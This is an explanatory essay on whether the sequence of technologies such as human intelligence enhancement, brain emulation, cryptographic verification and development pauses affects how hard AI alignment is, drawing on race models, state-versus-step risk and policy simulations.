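# Does the order in which transformative technologies arrive change the difficulty of AI alignment?

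## What does it mean for the order of technologies to matter?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes an early statement of the problem from 2014, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that researchers should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Much of the worry concerns advanced AI, which would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research.

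The difficulty of alignment will depend on what AI systems are like, and may also depend on which other technologies exist when someone builds them. Some writers argue that alignment would go better if certain technologies came first, such as ways of raising human intelligence or of checking how rival laboratories use their computers. Others think some of those technologies would make matters worse, or that nobody can choose the order.

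The difficulty of alignment here means the amount of safety work, time and skill people need before they can build advanced AI safely. Safety work is research that makes AI safer, as opposed to capability work, which makes it more powerful. There are reasons to expect the amount needed to vary with circumstances. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that alignment experiments on current models are most useful if the first advanced AI has a similar design, and that researchers become more certain of the design as the date approaches. Later models may also be easier to work with because they understand instructions better. McAleese adds that the field is growing, so more people can work on subproblems in parallel, though large fields sometimes become less productive per person. Extra researchers don't make the problem easier, but they do add to the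 resources available to solve it. This distinction matters because some of the proposed technologies would only give researchers more time.

Scale may matter as well. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) is a theoretical paper on how fast to expand a technology whose dangers are uncertain. In one extension of its model, a harmful technology becomes safe at a rate that depends on time and on the technology's scale, and the rate falls or stays the same as scale increases. If that is right, a year of safety work achieves at least as much before mass deployment as after it, other things being equal. The paper assumes this relationship and does not measure it.

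### Three separate claims

Discussions of sequence tend to run together three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- The order in which technologies arrive changes how hard alignment is.
- The order changes the total risk of catastrophe, from AI and from everything else.
- People can change the order on purpose.

An order of technologies that makes alignment easier could also make catastrophe more likely. Delaying advanced AI gives alignment researchers more time, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that a well-aligned AI might have removed. McAleese's examples include synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules).

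*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) simulates a case in which caution backfires even when AI is the only danger considered. The paper compares fixed rules for slowing AI development while varying how productive safety research is. When safety research was a quarter as productive as in the fitted model, a rule that capped risk raised the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Weak research forced a much longer slowdown, so the total danger rose even though the level at any given time was lower. Under the same assumption, a pause that kept safety research going lowered the chance by 20.5 percentage points. These comparisons depend on the convention for measuring hazard, so the mechanism is probably more reliable than the figures.

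Doubts that technology can be deliberately steered predate the AI debate. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones. In the long run, he thought, that would require ending all technological progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the essay, including von Neumann's estimate that attempts to separate secret military science from open science work for perhaps five years. That is too short to suppress a weapon for good, but it could be long enough to build a defence first.

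### Differential technological development

Differential technological development is the policy of slowing technologies that raise risk and speeding up those that lower it. The practice may be very old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in Warring States China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

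The term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the passage, which Nielsen reprints with commentary, Bostrom concedes that somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that no ban is completely effective. But he argues that people can affect the rate of development and potentially the sequence, so they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, that meant deploying defences before many independent powers had offensive capabilities. For biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

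Bostrom restated the idea as a principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* reproduces the text. The new version refers to retarding and accelerating "development" instead of "implementation", so it clearly covers the research stage. It places special emphasis on existential risk and counts protection against natural hazards as a benefit, alongside protection against other technologies. Bostrom used the same wording in 2019, as the introductory essay *Differential technological development* shows.

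People who accept this principle can still disagree about which technology should come first. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies to speed up. He argued that it would help people survive nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. Nielsen suspects that few people today would regard work on superintelligence as an example of the policy, and notes that around 2002 more people were worrying in public about nanotechnology than about AI. But Sandberg reports that the AI safety community still debates whether the danger of remaining in a vulnerable world is a reason for "a cautious but speedy approach to AI".

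The idea later moved into research policy. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) presented it to governments and funders as one of several perspectives for managing a portfolio of technologies, with low-emission energy as the model case. *Beyond Defensive Technology* lists another idea that grew out of it, "def/acc" or defensive acceleration, set out by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

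The policy, if it works, works by changing the relative speeds of technologies, which is different from wanting more or less progress overall. *Differential technological development* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who imagines magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living through the following century would have a much better time, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. Speeding up every technology equally doesn't change the order in which they arrive.

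### The technological completion conjecture

One objection is that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually build it. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated this more precisely as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. Sandberg illustrates it with Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which became the helicopter centuries later, and with the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991.

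The reasoning behind the conjecture is that even an unfunded line of research gets easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough to finish it. Bostrom adds that the conjecture is not true by definition. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but no amount of effort could reach it, or if people never developed something they could have developed, even while research in general continued. One can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met, since research might stop before the work is complete.

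Someone who accepts the conjecture can still care about the order in which technologies arrive, because it concerns only which capabilities people will eventually have. It leaves open when they get them, who gets them first, and what protections exist at the time. Bostrom accepts that directing research funds can bring some capabilities sooner, and says that the results of obtaining them all may depend on the order in which they are developed.

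Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. Either order leads to both ships and vaccines, but the order affects who dies along the way. The example is a little too simple, though, because European vaccines would have protected nobody in the Americas unless someone had brought them across and used them. Bostrom himself warns that having a capability does not mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all.

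The case for caring about order also rests on the assumption that humanity would be safe if it discovered every possible technology at once, and that only certain orderings on the way there are dangerous. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* states this assumption explicitly. Nobody knows whether it is true. If the full set includes a cheap weapon that no defence can stop, a good order only postpones the disaster.

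The order of some technologies is easier to change than that of others. Some technologies depend on others, as telescopes depend on clear glass, and no policy can reverse that. Some arrive from several inventors at about the same time because the preconditions have been met. But Sandberg also describes "sleeping beauties", such as semaphore systems for long-range communication, which people understood long before anyone invested in them. Many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and their order is then largely an accident of funding and attention. That order can have lasting effects, because an early technology may attract investment and shape the regulations that apply to later ones.

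### State risk, step risk and technology coupling

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplied three more terms that the debate relies on.

A state risk is a danger that accumulates as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect it.

A step risk is a danger that comes with a single transition, and its size does not depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes. AI Impacts gives the example of a minefield, where running across is no safer than walking.

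State risks are a reason to hurry, because each year spent in the vulnerable state adds to the total risk. Step risks give no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the danger depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. McAleese agrees, arguing that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks, so total risk would stop rising after the transition. That is a strong assumption, and Sandberg thinks it entirely possible that some risks would defeat even a superintelligence, or that its existence would introduce new ones, in which case building it would be a step into another risky state.

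Technology coupling means that work on one technology brings another nearer. For example, brain research meant to produce a working copy of a human mind might first give engineers what they need for neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person's brain. A funder who pays for the safer of two coupled technologies may therefore get the more dangerous one first.

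### Technologies that reduce risk

Sandbrink and colleagues contrast "risk-increasing" technologies with three types of technology that could offset the risk. One type, safety technologies, modifies the risky technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that began to reduce the risk of misuse in the 1960s. It is also an example of bad sequencing, because the military resented the locks, fitted them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features added late to a project often do little.

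Defensive technologies reduce the danger from a risky technology but leave that technology as it is. A universal vaccine, for example, would protect people from a whole class of laboratory-modified viruses without changing the viruses or the laboratories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of relying on defence alone as a strategy for AI, because the defences would have to be good enough in every relevant domain, including blocking all weapons of mass destruction. Defence might still avert some of the risks.

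Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Sandberg puts alignment research squarely within this scheme. If powerful AI arrives before anyone has a method of ensuring its safety, disaster seems likely, so the methods should come first. The technologies in dispute are one stage further back. Their advocates hope they would help people finish the safety work, or give them longer to do it. Five come up repeatedly:

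- Genetic enhancement of intelligence. This is one form of cognitive enhancement, which covers any biological or technical means of raising human intelligence. The genetic route leans on polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
- Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, or write signals to it, and link it to a computer.
- Whole brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would.
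- Mature biotechnology, with its vaccines and its engineered pathogens.
- Cryptographic verification, which would let a developer prove a claim about a computation, such as how it trained a model, to people who do not trust it.

Some of these technologies fit the typology better than others. Sandberg lists trustworthy verification methods among the safety technologies, and an emulated brain would be a substitute for an AI designed from scratch. Biotechnology can both increase and reduce risk. Enhanced intelligence and brain-computer interfaces fit none of the types well, because they act on researchers, who might do capability work as readily as safety work.

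There are two questions to ask about each candidate technology. The first is whether it would help, and the answer may differ for alignment and for total risk. The second is whether it can arrive early enough to have its effect before advanced AI does. For example, if parents select an embryo this year, the resulting person will not be doing alignment research for another two decades.

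## How could an earlier technology change the difficulty of alignment?

An earlier technology could affect the people who work on alignment, the time they have, the competition around them, their tools for checking results, or the speed of AI development itself. Only some of these effects would make the problem easier, while the rest would change the odds that people solve it in time.

More capable researchers would do the same safety work faster. McAleese suggests they might speed up alignment research more than AI development in general, because people can build AI by trial and error, while aligning it may take foresight.

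Other technologies would give people more time before superintelligence arrives. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One country could not delay it that long alone. In another proposal, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* draws on, the same group estimates that a rival would catch up in only about a year if the leading country's developers halted. A technology that made an agreement between rivals enforceable could therefore delay superintelligence far longer than one country's restraint could.

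A laboratory in a race may skip safety work even when everyone knows what work to do. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of Bostrom's chapter on strategy, he argued in 2014 that racing reduces investment in safety and makes collaboration less likely. McAleese adds that war, or just worse relations between major powers, could intensify the competition.

Better ways to check whether alignment methods work probably come closest to making alignment itself easier. McAleese argues that humanity is less likely to succeed if it must solve the problem from first principles or in a single attempt. Concrete tests would let researchers try a method, watch it fail and improve it, as capability researchers already do. Being able to check a rival's conduct eases the pressure to race but doesn't change the technical problem.

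A technology that brings any of these gains may also speed up AI, either through technology coupling or because smarter people do capability work too. The net effect depends on whether alignment work or capability work speeds up more.

### A simple race

Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace safety work would take another 30 years and capability work another 20. Advanced AI would then arrive ten years before anyone knew how to make it safe.

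If a new technology multiplies the speed of safety work by *a* and the speed of capability work by *b*, safety work takes 30/*a* years and capability work takes 20/*b* years. Safety work finishes first only if 30/*a* is less than 20/*b*, so *a*/*b* must exceed 1.5.

A technology that doubles the speed of both safety and capability work fails this test. Safety work then takes 15 years and capability work takes 10, so advanced AI still comes first, though the gap shrinks from ten years to five. If the technology instead triples the speed of safety work and raises the speed of capability work by half, safety work takes 10 years and capability work takes 13.3, so safety work finishes first. A policy that cuts the speed of capability work by more than a third would also pass, even if it didn't help safety researchers.

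The required ratio rises the later the technology arrives. If it arrives after *t* years, safety work has 30 − *t* years left at the old pace and capability work has 20 − *t*, so *a*/*b* must exceed (30 − *t*)/(20 − *t*). This threshold is 2 after ten years, 3 after fifteen and 6 after eighteen. A modest technology that is available now can therefore help more than a powerful one that arrives when capability work is nearly finished.

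The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Nobody can hurry some tasks, such as watching how a system behaves over several years of use. If five of the 30 years of safety work are like this, tripling the speed of the rest gives 5 + 25/3, or 13.3 years. That is exactly how long capability work takes in the successful case above, so the lead disappears. Capability work has slow tasks as well, such as building data centres, and counting those would help safety.
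- The two kinds of work are not separate. Safety researchers often need capable models to experiment on, and some of what they learn makes AI more useful and so speeds up capability work.
- Safety work is not simply finished or unfinished. Half-finished work may still lower the chance of catastrophe.
- A technology might shrink the 30 years of work instead of speeding it up. Halving the work has the same effect on the race as doubling the speed, but only the first makes alignment easier in the strict sense. It may also do more good, since a careless laboratory with no talented safety researchers would benefit too.

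### Bostrom's preferred order

The race model covers only AI. Bostrom also asked which dangerous technology humanity should face first, and in 2014 he again put superintelligence ahead of advanced nanotechnology, for the same reason as in 2002. In a passage that the 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* reproduces, he wrote that superintelligence could virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, though he called these comparatively small. He thought it would also reduce the risk of accidents with new technologies, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and better recognise when to take precautions. All of this holds only if the superintelligence is aligned.

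Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI and nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks in full, and the total is 19 percent. If AI comes first and an aligned AI cuts the nanotechnology risk to 1 percent, the total is about 11 percent.

But rushing to develop AI first could easily erase this benefit. If rushing doubles AI's risk to 20 percent, the total risk is about 21 percent, which is worse than in the original order. McAleese makes this objection to what he calls the "reordering" strategy. He proposes slowing down the other dangerous technologies instead, so that AI arrives before them without taking time away from alignment research.

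Cognitive enhancement is different because its main value is in preparing people for AI. Bostrom expected better human cognition to speed up almost everything, including machine intelligence and work on controlling it. Advanced AI would then arrive sooner, but people might be better prepared for it, and they would spend less time exposed to state risks. In the race model, doubling both speeds does not help alignment, but it cuts the wait for advanced AI from 20 years to 10. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, includes the counterargument that enhancement could be dangerous because it is itself a possible path to superintelligence.

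The map also includes an argument for starting AI research early, which assumes that society will prepare seriously only once it sees a large research effort under way. An early effort starts from weaker technology, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more years for preparation. Now that large efforts exist, the argument gives little reason to go faster. It is still relevant to proposals for delay, because extra years may help very little if nobody takes the problem seriously during them.

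### Trading state risk against step risk

To compare building superintelligence sooner with building it later, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving alignment would take about 50 years.

McAleese took estimates of state risks, the dangers that build up during a delay, from *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per century. Natural pandemics carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000, as do all other natural hazards combined. Together these risks add about 0.003 percentage points a year, about 1/300 of the risk that a year of alignment research removes. If they were the only other dangers, McAleese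 says, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

Other new technologies are a stronger reason to hasten AI. Ord estimates the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. If these are independent, the combined risk is about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese concludes that hastening AI might reduce total risk if these dangers are growing or turn out to be larger than AI risk.

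Comparing century totals can mislead because a decision to delay depends on how much each risk changes per year. Spread evenly over a century, 8 percent is about 0.08 points a year, a twelfth of the gain from alignment research. A ten-year delay would then cut AI risk from 50 to 40 percent and bring the total risk to about 40.5 percent. Even if the entire 8 percent fell within those ten years, the total would be about 45 percent. Delay would raise the total risk only if alignment research were also much less effective. For example, if ten years of research removed only one point of AI risk and the entire 8 percent fell within that time, the total would be about 53 percent, compared with 50 percent without a delay.

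McAleese argues that estimates within an order of magnitude are good enough for this purpose. That seems right for state risks, where the margin is 300 to 1. The argument is weaker for the other technologies, because a tenfold error in the rate of alignment progress would make the two sides of the comparison nearly equal.

A more speculative objection is that people may be underestimating the dangers of waiting. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, attributes this argument to Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but see no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so something must stop nearly all stars from producing one. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been. Other dangers, including ones nobody has thought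 of, would then deserve more weight. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. A commenter on the post also points out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

### What a year of delay buys

McAleese assumes that a year of research removes a fixed amount of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* drops that assumption. Its model follows a laboratory through the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its safety findings reduce the danger from every later AI model.

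Operating the current model carries a state risk, and moving to a stronger one carries a step risk. In the main scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of that risk in the last three months. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent, so the comparisons between policies are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

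The paper then assumes that the laboratory has a one-year lead, so no stage of development may come more than 12 months late, and compares ways of using that lead under ten sets of assumptions. "Compute floors" reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. A pause stops capability research for a year and moves its computing power to either safety research or customers. A ceiling slows development whenever the monthly risk would exceed a set limit. The table shows by how many percentage points each policy lowers the chance of catastrophe, so a negative number means the policy raises it.

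| Assumption | Compute floors | Pause, with safety research | Pause, serving customers | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | 6.4 | −24.5 |
| Half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | 8.2 | −20.8 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 68.1 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 60.1 |
| Productivity triples as AI improves | 63.2 | 55.3 | 13.4 | 65.0 |
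| Half of safety knowledge carries over to the final models | 47.2 | 41.9 | 9.5 | −1.9 |
| Safety research scales with computing power | 70.9 | 67.8 | 16.6 | 73.7 |
| A fifth of safety computing also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | 12.3 | −23.9 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after the period ends | 60.3 | 54.3 | 11.2 | 19.8 |
| Danger from operating the final model continues | 64.3 | 55.5 | 11.8 | 52.3 |

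A year of delay helps far more when safety research is productive. The pause with safety research takes off 20.8 points when that research is weak and 54.8 points in the main scenario. Even in the main scenario, a pause that sends the computing power to customers takes off less than a quarter as much. Technologies that provide more time and technologies that improve researchers therefore make each other more valuable.

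Spillover does surprisingly little harm to the pause, which still takes off 48.7 points when a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advances capability. The ceiling does much worse under the same assumption because it starts to slow development only late, when the current model is already dangerous, so the extra months add a lot of exposure.

In the paper's model, a short pause reduces total danger if the safety research done during it removes more of the danger still ahead than the pause itself adds. The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, on a scale where 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start, a month of research removes about 8.6 percent of the 1.386 still ahead, or 0.119, while a month's pause adds 0.002. By month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the AI system in use is dangerous and little hazard remains ahead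 for research to reduce.

If safety research achieves nothing, most ways of slowing down add danger. Compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, and making researchers work with older AI models raises it by 16.8. A year's pause at the very start lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. This result assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. Many people worry that a stockpile of unused computing power would instead make development dangerously abrupt once a pause ended.

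One policy in the paper applies sequencing within AI development. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, that path takes an eighth of the computing supply instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. The policy keeps monthly risk under the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario. At that minimum, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If regulators could rule out productivity below the main scenario's, a different version of the policy would reduce customers' loss to 4.1 percent. A technology that measured how well safety research works would therefore be useful even if it didn't improve that research.

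It is sometimes better to do the safety research later. If early lessons lose half their value by the time the final models arrive, and safety research becomes three times as productive along the way, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start to just after month nine. The gain from waiting is small, since the pause then takes off 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

### Learning by waiting

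Delay can also help people find out whether a technology is dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* models a firm that learns about its technology partly by expanding it and partly by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible, so if a harmful side effect shows up only after several years, a firm that expanded slowly faces a smaller problem. But if the technology turns out to be good, the slow firm has given up benefits in the meantime.

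The paper recommends that the regulator cap how far the technology can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. It proves that this policy gives society the best guaranteed outcome even though the regulator may not know what the firm has learned or how much the firm stands to gain from taking risks. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

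In this model, slow growth has value even if nobody does any safety work, as long as people learn something by waiting. An earlier technology could add to that value by making harm visible sooner, for instance through better monitoring. How much people learn just by waiting is an open question. According to the paper, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. That judgement relies on hindsight, and a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking. The model has only one firm and one regulator, so it does not cover a rival country that refuses to slow down.

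## Would more intelligent humans make alignment easier?

People could raise their own intelligence before they build machines that exceed it. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, suggested that this indirect route to superintelligence may be the most attractive. It would involve genetic engineering and new institutions that improve collective intelligence and wisdom. He didn't expect enhanced people to keep up with machines, because computers can ultimately process far more information than any biological brain. Although enhancement would also bring superintelligence sooner, he thought it better on balance for more competent people to oversee the transition.

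In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect greater human intelligence to help safety work more than capability work. Engineers can build a powerful AI by trial and error, but controlling one takes foresight, because a serious failure of control may leave nobody able to try again.

In the simple race model, safety work takes 30 years and capability work takes 20. Suppose safety work is all thinking, while half of capability work is experiments and construction that smarter people can't speed up. If enhancement triples the speed of thinking, safety work takes 10 years and capability work takes 13.3, so safety work finishes first even though thinking sped up equally in both fields. The assumption about experiments favors safety work, though, since smarter people would probably also choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

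### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that people at today's level of intelligence can solve alignment. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that unenhanced researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible but wrong solution that kills everyone.

In 2004, before MIRI held this view, it planned to build a safe superintelligence itself. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, recalls urging it that year to warn people about unsafe AI and explore ways of amplifying human intelligence.

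Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares now set out the case for enhancement in If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Their argument has four premises:

- Alignment is solvable, but today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right.
- People somewhat more intelligent than the best scientists in history might be able to tell the difference.
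- Those people would still have ordinary human motives.
- They would have years or decades to work, without a race to build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers with alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to turn lead into gold. Unlike the alchemists' mistakes, a mistake about superintelligence might wipe out humanity. They point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, to show that people can sometimes manage without repeated correction. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

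Einstein is an awkward example, because he spent his last decades on a unified field theory that failed. Finding the right answer from little evidence is a different skill from knowing whether it is right, and alignment researchers would need both. Since nobody beyond Einstein's level exists, we can't check whether such people would have the second skill.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page from If Anyone Builds It, invites biotechnologists, funders and policymakers to work on enhancement. It adds that smarter people could lower the risk of extinction even if they never solved alignment, because they might design better treaties, policies and professional rules. That would reduce total risk without making alignment easier.

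### Benson-Tilsen's arguments

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably reduce total risk from AI. He admits that he holds this view partly because Yudkowsky does, but he also gives his own arguments.

One argument that more intelligent humans would make alignment easier is that there are fewer ways to get a good outcome than a bad one. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do afterwards. Likewise, it takes less understanding to build an AI that causes havoc than one that benefits people. Benson-Tilsen concludes that good outcomes require more ideas, and therefore more brainpower.

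That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a task that needs more ideas does not necessarily gain more from each extra thinker. If people had ideas twice as fast, alignment and capability work would both take half as long, and the same one would still finish first.

Benson-Tilsen's argument is stronger when combined with his view, which is close to Bostrom's, that people get only one attempt at aligning advanced AI because failure kills everyone. People trying to build AI of any kind can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure. If he is right, only capability researchers can replace some of their thinking with experiments. How far this holds depends on how much researchers can learn about stronger AI systems from weaker ones.

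Benson-Tilsen also thinks it might help if the leaders of capability research were smarter. Most of them don't want everyone to die, he says, so they would stop if they understood that their work would cause this. A smarter leader might feel the danger of AI while it still seemed abstract to others, just as someone very comfortable with exponential growth can be afraid of a pandemic as soon as they see the first thousand cases. He grants that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete.

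However, even a leader who fully understands the danger might keep going, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Greater intelligence would not remove that incentive, though it might help the rivals reach an agreement.

A capability researcher today can dismiss warnings by saying that the critics don't understand AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would be harder if many people were plainly smarter and better informed, and nearly all of them said that nobody should build it. He assumes that enhanced people would agree with him about the danger.

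### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord devised to expose status quo bias. Someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad should consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If so, they should explain why the present level is best.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and he finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is exactly the safest. He concludes that raising it would probably reduce the risk, though he notes that this is not really a proof.

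The test only works against people who object to both raising and lowering intelligence. A critic who thinks that intelligence helps capability work more than safety work can consistently say that a less intelligent humanity would be safer. Suppose a fall in intelligence cut the speed of capability work by 60 percent and of safety work by 30 percent. In the race model, capability work would then take 50 years and safety work about 43, so safety work would finish first. Benson-Tilsen answers no to his opening question, which already assumes much of what the critic disputes.

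One can also defend the status quo directly. Benson-Tilsen does this in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects the arguments against his own position. He doesn't believe all of them as stated, but says some give him real pause. One is that institutions, including whatever ability they have to regulate dangerous technology, have adapted to people as they are now. Rapid change could disrupt that ability, through conflict over enhancement or because regulators can't keep up. This seems a good answer to the reversal test, although it applies more to fast enhancement than to gradual enhancement.

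Even if the test is right about the direction of the effect, it doesn't show how large the benefit would be, and the gain may be too small for safety work to finish first. It also doesn't show that a large increase in intelligence would have the same effect as a small one. Benson-Tilsen mostly has large increases in mind, perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points.

### Where would the extra brainpower go?

Most geniuses today do not work on alignment. A commenter on Wei Dai's post argues that existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. More geniuses would speed up both capability and alignment research, and the world would probably reach the same bad outcome sooner.

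The commenter considers two ways in which enhancement might still help. First, some people may be smart enough to advance dangerous AI but not smart enough to see that they shouldn't, and enhancement might help them see it. The commenter doubts this, because awareness of AI risk seems roughly unrelated to raw intelligence. Second, smarter executives and officials might make better decisions. But enhancement is unlikely to produce tens of millions of geniuses before superintelligence arrives, and the most intelligent people are often not in charge.

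The small size of the safety field makes the outlook somewhat better than this suggests. Suppose that 1,000 people work on safety and 20,000 on capability, and that enhancement adds the equivalent of 2,100 more researchers. If the newcomers divide in the same proportion as existing researchers, both fields speed up by 10 percent. For safety work to finish first in the race model, about 29 percent of the newcomers would have to choose safety, which is six times the existing share. If enhancement added four times as many researchers, 12.5 percent would be enough. The required share would never fall below about 7 percent, however many researchers enhancement added.

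This calculation assumes that a field's speed rises in proportion to the number of people in it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons why alignment might gain less than that:

- Capability researchers can quickly tell whether an idea works. The most important alignment problems may not appear until advanced AI exists.
- Capability ideas combine easily. For instance, researchers can use a new training method with many different models. Alignment ideas are often discoveries about what can't work, which narrow the search without opening up many new projects.
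- Capability researchers can work in parallel. An alignment researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before making useful progress, so extra people tend to duplicate one another's efforts.
- Alignment depends more on patience, humility and a habit of looking for ways a system could fail. These are less closely related to IQ than technical problem-solving is.

If these points are right, alignment would gain mainly from a few extremely intelligent people, while capability work would also gain from many moderately intelligent ones. These points also weaken the earlier example in which enhancement tripled the speed of thinking. If ten of the 30 years of safety work depended on traits that enhancement didn't improve, safety work would still take 16.7 years, and capability work would finish first, in 13.3 years.

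Benson-Tilsen also distinguishes between large training runs that scale up proven ideas and exploratory research into new ones. Governments can detect and regulate the data centres that large training runs need. Exploratory researchers can work with ordinary computers, and the difficulty of the ideas limits them more than money does. Enhancement might therefore give the biggest direct boost to the research that is hardest to regulate. Large training projects would also gain, because they could recruit many of the enhanced people by offering money and status.

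Regulators would probably gain less. They already know many of the arguments they need, and much of their work is explaining the danger, negotiating rules and waiting for people to change their minds. Most of the people involved would already be alive and might never receive much enhancement.

In part 1, Benson-Tilsen replies that if society steers its most intelligent people into dangerous work, finding a way to change this is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. He also doubts the sincerity of critics who think society would misuse extra intelligence but don't spend their time trying to fix society. The first reply is partly convincing, but enhanced people would have to solve the problem before they made it worse. The second is weak, because someone can see that society has a serious flaw without knowing how to fix it.

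### Are more able people more concerned about AI?

The case for enhancement would be much stronger if smarter researchers worried more about AI or chose safety work more often. Both sides offer little evidence on this, and most of it is anecdotal.

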